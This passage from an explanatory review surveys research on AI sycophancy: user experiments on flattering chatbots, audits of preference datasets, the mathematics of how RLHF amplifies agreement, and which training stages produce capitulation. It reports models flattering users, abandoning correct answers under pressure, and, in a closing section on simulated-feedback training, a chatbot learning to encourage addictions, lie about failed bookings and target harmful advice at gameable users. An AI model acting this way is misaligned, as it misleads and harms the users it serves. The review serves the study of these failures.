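Agreement doesn't always make people more extreme. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether conversations with AI moved people's decisions further in the direction they already leaned. The study compared a control group with people who used an ordinary model, which the researchers had shown to be sycophantic, and with people who used a deliberately more sycophantic version. It reports that decisions became less extreme and that this effect did not change substantially during the experiment.

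The worry about polarization depends on people taking a chatbot's agreement at face value. Someone who expects a chatbot to agree may learn little from its agreement and more from any reservations it mentions. This could help reconcile the depolarizing effects with the political experiments, where one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect. An agreeable model that still mentions the other side might have a different effect from one that leaves it out.

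### Self-image

Rathje and colleagues also found, as mentioned earlier, that people rated their own intelligence and empathy more highly after talking to agreeable chatbots. A conversation about politics provides little evidence of how empathetic someone is, so it is hard to explain this result as people learning about themselves.

The most detailed evidence on self-image comes from experiments about disputes between people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked four disputes in which readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Each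 participant saw one dispute and a reply that sided with either the poster or the readers.

The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the researchers made the two replies comparable by having GPT-4o rewrite its supportive replies to follow the argument of the critical Reddit comment while keeping its own style. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

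In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had modified the chatbot to be either sycophantic or critical, and the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants then rated how right they had been in the conflict and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing. They also rated the chatbot. The table shows the estimated difference between the sycophantic and critical conditions on seven-point scales, except for trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

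| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
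| Trust in the source's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the source's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these replies may have made people less willing to repair the relationship by keeping them focused on themselves.

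The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often interpreted neutral replies as support. The one-point difference in the live chat could therefore mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the critical one made them less sure, or both. If only the critical chatbot changed people's minds, the sycophantic one's higher ratings would reflect a preference its raters already had.

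The imagined disputes allow a rough version of the comparison with an uninvolved rater described earlier. Someone who imagines having written a stranger's post has less of their self-image at stake than someone discussing a real quarrel. If supportive replies earned higher ratings mainly by protecting self-image, sycophancy should raise ratings more for real conflicts. It raised the quality rating less, by 0.46 points in the live chat about real conflicts compared with 0.64 and 0.90 points in the imagined disputes. Either a general liking for supportive replies or a belief that GPT-4o had judged the disputes correctly would explain this. The comparison is only suggestive, because participants in the imagined disputes were trying to put themselves in the post author's place, and reading one reply differs in many ways from having an eight-turn conversation.

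### Whether more sycophancy earns more approval

Cheng and colleagues compared supportive replies with critical ones, so people may have preferred the supportive replies partly because they disliked being told they were wrong. The political experiments have the same problem because they compared validation with challenge. To find out whether sycophancy itself attracts people, researchers also need to compare sycophantic replies with a chatbot's ordinary replies.

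Naveed and Fain (2026) made that comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, the baseline had no added instructions, the "soft" version was told to be supportive but could raise gentle concerns, and the "hard" version was told to avoid contradicting the user. Standard tests confirmed that the versions behaved differently. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept an incorrect answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the soft version 44.7% and the hard version 8.7%.

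Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions: social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points less respectful than the baseline, 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.52 points less trustworthy. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. The baseline had the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26). Scores that high leave little room for improvement, which may be one reason extra sycophancy produced no detectable gain.

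The baseline was already rather sycophantic. It agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in a test where 50% would be neutral, and it usually gave more positive feedback on a piece of writing when users said they liked it. Plausibly, people dislike bluntness and contradiction but care little about agreement beyond what an ordinary chatbot gives them. If so, these ratings would encourage a developer to make the objective version more like the baseline but would give little reason to make it more sycophantic than that.

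With about 50 people for each version, however, the study could have missed a small increase in approval. A company running live tests on much larger groups might detect such an increase and select for it. The versions also differed in more than how much they agreed, because the objective one had instructions to correct people directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it.

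The discussions changed participants' opinions less than the political experiments might suggest. People changed their rating of the policy in about 37% of discussions, and neither this figure nor the average change in confidence differed significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, 9.7% with the hard version and 3.6% with the baseline, although the hard version should have been the most reassuring. The overall evidence for a difference between these rates was borderline after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

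The only significant difference in the direction of opinion change was that the objective version, compared with the baseline, moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the policy statement. Some participants had disagreed with the statement from the start, so this shift was not necessarily away from their own views. It also doesn't show that their new views were more accurate.

In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them using feedback from one of the versions. People who used the objective version added an average of 14.7 words, and those who used the soft version added 6.7. An automated grader scored the emails from 0 to 5. The average improvement ranged from 0.24 to 0.34 points across versions, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions after adjusting for the quality of the first draft. Based on the confidence intervals, a difference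 from the baseline of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely.

This differs from the debugging experiment, where agreement nearly eliminated the students' progress. The tasks may explain the difference. A complaint about noisy neighbors is fairly easy to write, and even a flattering editor can point out a missing detail. But a student who spends a debugging session pursuing the wrong idea can make no progress at all. Whether users' approval matches how much they were helped may therefore depend on how much correction they need.

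The results also support Batzner and colleagues' criticism of measuring sycophancy without human participants. The soft and hard versions differed by 36 percentage points in accuracy at the end of the pressure test, but the people who talked to them rated them similarly.

### Whether people notice, and whether noticing helps

Bo and colleagues asked their students whether the two chatbots had seemed different. Seven of the 24 described something related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Five mentioned other differences, including tone and formatting, and 12 noticed none. Some students blamed themselves for the chatbot's behavior. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because they had asked it uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any.

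Experience with chatbots seemed to help. The estimated loss of well-placed confidence was about 22 points for students who used language models less often and about 4 points for those who used them more. But frequent users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy. They may have had protective habits, such as checking suggestions before accepting them, though the study did not test this.

When people talk about their own lives or opinions, they may mistake support for impartiality. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical chatbot. In the political experiments, people thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

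This suggests another reason why people might prefer agreement. Someone who already thinks they are right will expect an accurate adviser to agree with them. They may rate the agreeable reply higher because they are trying to reward accuracy, even if they have no wish for praise and the reply has not changed them. In a developer's data, this would be hard to distinguish from a lasting preference for agreement. Telling raters to reward accuracy might not help much either, because they would believe they were already doing so.

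Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their ratings of it but didn't make its flattery less persuasive. Cheng and colleagues showed participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants rated replies they attributed to a person 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for trust in the source's integrity. But sycophancy affected their judgment of the dispute about equally whether they thought the source was a person or an AI.

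People can know that a reply comes from an AI without realizing that it is flattering them. The preprint suggests that sycophancy may lose its appeal once people can see it, much as people stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. Some students in Bo and colleagues' study said they already reacted this way to chatbots in everyday life. One said that agreement made them more cautious and that they would "rather have the chatbot be rude", but two others found a friendly tone encouraging. The students as a group gave both chatbots high ratings, so what people say about flattery may differ from how they rate it.

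Knowing that praise is flattery may not be enough to protect people from its effects. Participants in Fogg and Nass's experiment knew that the praise was unrelated to their work and responded to it anyway, but that was one small study with a much simpler computer. The newer experiments leave the question open because Bo and colleagues did not tell students that one chatbot was unusually agreeable, and Naveed and Fain instructed their chatbots not to reveal which version they were. A direct test would give everyone the same flattering reply, warn half of them that the model was built to agree, and compare the ratings.

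### Whether the change in the rater raises the rating

Researchers can put a number on the link between a change in the rater and the rating. Suppose a flattering reply makes people more convinced that they are right, by a points on average. Suppose also that each extra point of conviction makes people rate the same reply b points higher. Then

Total rise in rating = a × b + c

where c is the part of the rise that doesn't pass through conviction. A standing taste for agreement would contribute to c, as would any real merit in the reply. The effect of a changed mood would also fall under c, unless the experimenter measured mood separately. This way of dividing an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't is called mediation analysis.

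In Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment, sycophancy raised conviction by 1.03 points and the quality rating by 0.46 points compared with criticism. If the whole increase in the rating passed through conviction, b would be 0.46 / 1.03, or about 0.45. If b were only 0.1, conviction would account for about 0.10 of the 0.46 points, and c would be 0.36. The article reports the two effects separately and does not estimate b, so its results don't show which value of b is closer to the truth.

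The imagined disputes give some reason to think that c is not zero. If it were, b would have to be 0.31 in the experiment that varied the tone and 0.58 in the one that varied the stated source. Both experiments used the same four disputes and many of the same replies, so there is no obvious reason for conviction to raise ratings nearly twice as much in one as in the other. But the estimates are imprecise, and chance could explain the difference. There is stronger evidence that ratings can change without a matching change in conviction. Attributing a reply to a human raised the quality rating by 0.64 points but had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right.

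The other experiments also leave open whether flattery raises ratings by changing the rater. Bo and colleagues measured students' beliefs and their opinions of the chatbot, but the sycophantic chatbot didn't get higher ratings, so there was no increase for a change in beliefs to explain. Naveed and Fain found that the objective version received lower ratings and may have reduced confidence more often, but they didn't show that the people who lost confidence were the ones who gave the low ratings. Rathje and colleagues came closest by identifying which features of a conversation affected beliefs and which affected enjoyment. Their result suggests that changed beliefs contribute little to enjoyment, but it doesn't show whether people enjoy validation because it improves their view of themselves or because it satisfies a taste they already had.

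Even if the most convinced participants also gave the highest ratings, that would not show that conviction raises ratings, because people who like a reply for other reasons may be more willing to believe it. In the experiment that varied the stated source, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the source was objective. They may have accepted its verdict because they trusted it, but they may equally have considered it objective because it agreed with them.

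Cheng and colleagues varied the content, tone and stated source of the replies, while Bo and colleagues and Naveed and Fain varied the chatbot's instructions. As a result, none of the three teams can separate the effect of the rater's changed state from the effect of the reply that changed it. The unrelated quiz described earlier would avoid this problem, because it changes the rater's state separately from the reply.

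## Preference data and training checkpoints: how much agreement is rewarded

Developers train models on large collections of recorded choices between replies. The claim that these collections reward agreement comes mainly from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023). They found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, then looked for a cause in preference data. According to the summary in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

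Many later papers repeated the explanation, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that few of them tested it against earlier stages of training. The explanation holds only if raters choose agreement over correction and training on their choices makes a model more agreeable than it already was. Recent studies have tested both conditions, and the evidence for each is weaker than the usual account suggests.

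### What raters chose

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets. On the Chatbot Arena website, users put a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. For Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four replies.

The researchers used a language model to grade replies. After labeling the user's claim, as described earlier, the model rates the reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correction. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples and the verdict of five experts on 93% of another 99. Three of the researchers labeled the larger set and discussed their disagreements before settling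 on final answers, so the 92% figure partly reflects their own standard.

For each comparison, the team asked whether the chosen reply was more or less agreeable than the rejected one. The margin is the difference between the share of comparisons in which the chosen reply was more agreeable and the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Chosen reply less agreeable | Margin | Equal | Comparisons |
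|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, raters picked the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Results from two other graders pointed in the same direction. But unlike the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, these comparisons don't control for quality. The two replies in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been clearer or more complete.

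A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. The margins for different kinds of claim therefore matter more than the totals:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
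| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF fairly well but not Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for invalid moral claims, such as a user's mistaken view of who was at fault in a quarrel. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred replies that agreed less with such claims. They also preferred less agreement, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves. This category is probably the closest to flattery, but the other two datasets had too few examples of it for a comparison.

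In Chatbot Arena, the margin was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9 versus 12.5). Training on one dataset rather than the other could therefore produce a rather different reward.

One possible reason is that people judge replies differently when they wrote the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that data in which the same person writes the prompt and rates the replies will produce more sycophantic models, because raters tend to favor replies that match their own beliefs. Chatbot Arena voters normally rate replies to their own prompts. The 23.4-point margin on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, although HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers only played the user, has the larger margin overall. The datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions, so the contrast can't be attributed to this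 one feature.

### How a small margin grows in training

In the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, a 59% preference for the more agreeable reply corresponds to a score about 0.36 points higher, if the two replies differ only in how agreeable they are. The 52% preference in Community Alignment corresponds to about 0.10 points. How much these differences matter depends on how hard the developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high score.

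*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyzes a standard form of this training, which rewards the model for its replies but penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures the optimization pressure, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. This makes replies with higher rewards more common, and the effect compounds as β rises.

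Suppose the user has stated a false belief. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with it and 0 if it doesn't, and let the subscript 0 stand for an average over the starting model's replies. The paper proves that

share agreeing after training − share agreeing before = Cov₀(A, e^(βr)) / E₀[e^(βr)]

The covariance on the right is positive when agreeing replies tend to be the ones that training multiplies most. The denominator only rescales the result, so agreement grows if and only if the starting model's highly rewarded replies agree more often than its replies do overall.

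When the pressure is low, the formula reduces to something a developer could estimate from a sample of replies:

change in share agreeing ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward when correcting)

Here p is the share of replies that agreed at the start, and the difference in brackets is the mean reward gap. A little training increases agreement with the false belief if the gap is positive and reduces it if the gap is negative.

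An invented example shows how quickly the effect builds up. In it, 30% of the starting model's replies agree with the false belief, and every agreeing reply earns exactly 0.5 more reward than every correction. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of each agreeing reply by e^0.5, or 1.65. The agreeing replies then have a total weight of 0.30 × 1.65 = 0.495, against 0.70 for the corrections, so they make up 0.495 / 1.195, or 41%, of replies. At β = 4, the multiplier is e², or 7.39, and the share is 76%. The table also includes the smaller reward gaps implied by the audited datasets.

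| Reward gap in favor of agreement | Before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (as in Community Alignment) | 30% | 32% | 34% | 39% |
| 0.36 (as in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena) | 30% | 38% | 47% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% |

The table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict any real chatbot's behavior. The gaps of 0.10 and 0.36 come from all kinds of claims, including valid ones, while the formula concerns false beliefs. Also, β has no natural scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

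The starting share also matters. A model that starts out agreeing with a particular falsehood 1% of the time would agree with it only about 7% of the time at β = 4 with the 0.5 gap. The paper concludes that training does little damage where a model is already sure of its facts. Training can affect flattery more, because a model has no fixed answer to whether a café plan is good and will produce both flattering and critical replies.

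Under strong pressure, the average gap can mislead because training increasingly favors the few replies with the highest scores. If every agreeing reply earns 1 point, while 99 in 100 corrections earn nothing and one brilliant correction earns 3, the average strongly favors agreement. At β = 1, the share of agreeing replies rises from 30% to 49%. It then falls to 39% at β = 2 and about 9% at β = 3, as the brilliant correction becomes more common. Conversely, a reward model that usually favors correction but occasionally gives charming flattery an extreme score could pass a check at low pressure and fail at high pressure.

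A similar problem arises when raters' choices are converted into rewards. The paper shows that, when choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction. Near-unanimous choices weigh heavily in that average. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is plainly absurd. Agreement then wins 54% of all votes, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so correction earns the higher reward on average. The audit's margins measure how often the more agreeable reply won, not how lopsided the votes were, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee a positive reward gap.

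*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. The researchers took questions with known answers and added a user's wrong guess, as in a question about whether muscle can turn into fat followed by "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them all with public reward models trained on human preferences. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for reward models from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer than when they offered a guess.

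The reward therefore favored correction on most prompts. The minority where it favored agreement is still large enough to do harm, since these were factual questions that should have been easy to judge. However, the instructions may have influenced tone as well as content, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the gap could reflect a preference for the encouraging style of the agreeing replies. For a study of flattery, that confound is almost as interesting as the intended measurement, because flattery works partly through an encouraging style.

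They then tested whether the gap predicts behavior, using best-of-N sampling. The model writes N replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Raising N increases optimization pressure without any training. As N grew, the share of selected replies that agreed with the user rose where agreement had the higher average reward and fell where correction did. The same reward model supplied both the gap and the selection, so this result is unsurprising. But the gap was measured on one model's replies and the selection was made from another's, which shows that the bias came from the reward model and carried over to new text.

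Best-of-N can also turn a trivial gap into a large effect, because it uses only the order of the scores. In the invented case, every agreeing reply scores higher than every correction, so the user receives a correction only if all N replies are corrections. With four replies, the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.001. Real scores vary for many other reasons, and that variation would usually outweigh a gap as small as 0.001.

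The paper also compared one pair of models, a fine-tuned model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning on human preferences, and the second was more sycophantic. The mathematics also leads to a remedy, a penalty on agreement just large enough to cancel the growth, but it does not explain where the starting model's 30% came from.

### Agreement pressure without a human rater

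Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such a judge could introduce a preference for agreement on its own. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from a catalog of values observed in real conversations. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

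For each of 20 values, the team trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that favored its opposite. Training favored replies that the judge scored above the average for the same prompt. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test replies, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on the opposites, an overall difference of 2.95 points. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

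The difference grew during training, much as in the invented case above, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, with no sign of leveling off. The effect is still modest, since a judge with a neutral rubric produced a rate of 37.89% and emphasizing the values added only two points to that. The researchers had also picked these values because they expected them to cause problems. When they chose 20 values at random, some differences were positive and others negative.

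Each judge in this experiment applied a fixed rubric, with no human raters, and the model learned whatever the rubric rewarded. The developer's proxy failed because someone had described a good quality badly, which is a much simpler fault than a change in a rater's mood or self-image. Either fault can produce a sycophantic chatbot, so a developer who finds sycophancy in a model can't infer that users' feelings contributed to it.

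The same study's experiment with user profiles involved no training. The average rise in inappropriate agreement, reported earlier as 6.97 points, varied widely between models, with a rise of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile that belonged to someone else had little effect, so the models were responding to what the profile said about the user and not just to the extra text. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate of inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. A conversation full of personal details raised it by about two points, even when the details came from a different person.

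The effect was weaker when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the question, with a total rise of only 2.42 points. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by leaving the profile out when a user asks for a factual check or a frank opinion. Users can rate only the replies they receive, so if a deployed chatbot has already adapted to their profiles, its approval ratings will come from conversations that contain more agreement than they would have without the profiles.

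### Sycophancy before preference training

If raters' choices were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic at the stage where developers train on those choices. Yang and colleagues looked for this jump in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. For each model, they compared the base version, the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, and the final release.

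They used three tests. SycEval starts with mathematical and medical questions that the model answers correctly, then measures how often the model switches to a wrong answer when a user pressures it. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views before asking the model to take a side, and a score of 50% means the model agrees with them as often as it disagrees. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating the feelings of someone who behaved badly or avoiding direct advice.

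| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
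| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the fine-tuned model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were for OLMo 3. It did not make SmolLM3 more sycophantic on any test. Across all nine comparisons, the score rose by about a quarter of a point on average.

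The 92% figure slightly overstates how close the fine-tuned models were to the later ones. A model with no leaning would score 50% on the opinion test, so leaning is better measured by the distance above 50%. Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above 50% after fine-tuning and 42 points above it after preference training. By this measure, most of the leaning (83%) was still present before preference training.

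Averages also hide some changes that matter for flattery. After preference training, OLMo 3 offered emotional validation to 87.6% of people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, up from 74.0%. But it also questioned their account of events more often, accepting it in 70.5% of replies, down from 87.7%. In the other two model families, preference training reduced emotional validation.

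The biggest late increase came from a stage that doesn't depend on approval. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose by 11.7 points in its last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model earns reward for answers a program can check. Yang and colleagues don't establish why, but the result makes it harder to treat a rise in sycophancy as a sign that raters liked it.

The team also found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreement with a user's opinion from disagreement, and measured how strongly different training texts activated it. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were all for fine-tuning. Many of these featured personas and contained words such as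 "pleased" and "glad".

Comparing volumes may understate the effect of preference data, because preference training teaches a model the difference between a chosen reply and a rejected one. A dataset could score low on average and still teach agreement if the chosen replies consistently scored higher than the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues found this consistent gap in all three families. The direction is also an imperfect measure, because when they amplified it strongly, models tended to answer "Agree" even where pleasing the user meant disagreeing with a statement.

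These findings fit the covariance theorem better than they first appear to, because the theorem concerns only the change from a starting point, and the fine-tuned model used as the starting point here was already sycophantic. If public reward models favor correction on most factual prompts and agreement on a substantial minority, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found, some scores should rise and others fall.

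How much we can learn about human approval from the study depends on who chose the preferred replies. Yang and colleagues sort the data by training stage and source, but don't separate choices made by people from choices made by other models. They identify none of it as ratings from live users. Developers of open models often have a language model judge the replies, and wherever that happened, preference training could pass on human approval only indirectly. The study is therefore a fair test of whether preference training in general causes sycophancy, but a weak test of how training on users' thumbs-up clicks would affect it.

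Approval may also have influenced the models earlier than the stage labels suggest. Much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger commercial models that had already been trained on preferences. If those models had learned to flatter, the small models could have learned to do so by imitating them. In a preliminary check, a separate collection of human preferences activated the sycophancy direction less than either kind of training data did. That is weak evidence against the idea, but it can't show what the commercial models had learned. The three models studied are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may develop differently.

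### Deference and capitulation

Other studies disagree about which training stage sycophancy comes from. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, review research that variously traces it to the base model, fine-tuning and preference training. In 2022, one team found that large base models already agreed with users' opinions and that training on human feedback neither added to this nor removed it. Another researcher repeated part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

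Yao and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer when a user's suggestion outweighs its initial preference. Suppose one model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 2 points of log-odds, and another prefers it by only 1 point. If a user's suggestion moves both models 1.5 points towards the wrong answer, only the second changes its answer. Counting changed answers would make the second model look more sycophantic, though the user influenced both equally.

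The researchers measured the lead and the push separately by using multiple-choice questions and reading the probability that a model assigned to each letter. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families on four datasets. Some prompts included a claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and the researchers varied who made the claim and how reliable that person was. In other tests, the user objected after the model answered.

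Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim swayed it more than an unreliable source's did. Later training changed the size of these effects and made models hold their answers more firmly, but it did not change how they ranked the sources. One would expect this from a model that has learned to predict human writing, where a professor's answer is usually right.

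When a user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint dropped its answer more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally certain. If the user also named an alternative, most of the later checkpoints gave up answers they were confident in almost as often as answers they were unsure of. The researchers interpret this as compliance, because a model weighing evidence would have resisted more when it was more certain.

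Some of the later checkpoints had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, so learning to imitate conversations was enough to make a model capitulate. Preference training may strengthen this tendency. One of the studies that Yao and colleagues review found that capitulation grew mainly during preference training.

This distinction helps explain Yang and colleagues' odd finding that base models scored higher than fine-tuned ones on SycEval. The test's rebuttals always name a wrong answer, some add an invented citation, and half appear before the question. Much of the test therefore measures deference to a claim, which Yao and colleagues also found in base models, and a base model that only weakly favors the right answer is easily swayed. Neither test covers praise for a person's work, but ELEPHANT's questions about emotional validation come closer. Base models scored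 low on those questions, and fine-tuning produced most of the increase.

### Why a recorded choice can't show an induced change

Like a developer's log of clicks, a preference dataset records the rater's choice but not the rater's state before and after reading. The best-of-N and checkpoint tests used only reward models and scripted users, with no raters.

The audit contains one hint that some users already preferred validation before they read the replies. Its grader recorded whether users had seemed receptive to disagreement, and the preference for validating replies was stronger among those who had not. Their resistance showed in their own messages, before the chosen reply could have affected it. But people who resist correction may also be the ones whom praise affects most, and the data can't separate these explanations.

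Comparing two replies hides changes in a rater's mood better than changes in the rater's beliefs. Raters have usually read both replies before voting, so if the first one put them in a good mood, the second could seem better too, and part of the effect would cancel out. A changed belief would not cancel out in this way. If the first reply convinced a café owner that a plan was good, the owner would probably think less of a second reply that questioned it. Thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI used as a reward for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, involve no comparison, so a passing good mood can have its full effect on the reward.

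## Training experiments with simulated user feedback

Recorded preferences show what raters chose but not why. Researchers who design simulated raters know exactly what each one rewards and can observe what a chatbot learns from the ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate users, then trained a well-behaved chatbot to earn the simulated users' approval. The chatbot learned to encourage addictions and to lie about failed bookings. When only a few users rewarded harmful advice, it learned to give such advice mainly to them.

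The researchers use "feedback gaming" to mean obtaining positive feedback by harmful means such as deception or manipulation. A gameable user is someone from whom a chatbot can get positive feedback this way. The experiments show what training does when some ratings come from gameable users, but they can't show how common such users are, because the researchers set that number.

### The training loop

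The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for it, enough that the chatbot never saw the same one twice. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current version of the chatbot talks to simulated users, one conversation per opening.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
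3. The researchers label the top sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignore the rest.
4. They update the chatbot to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, then start again with the new version.

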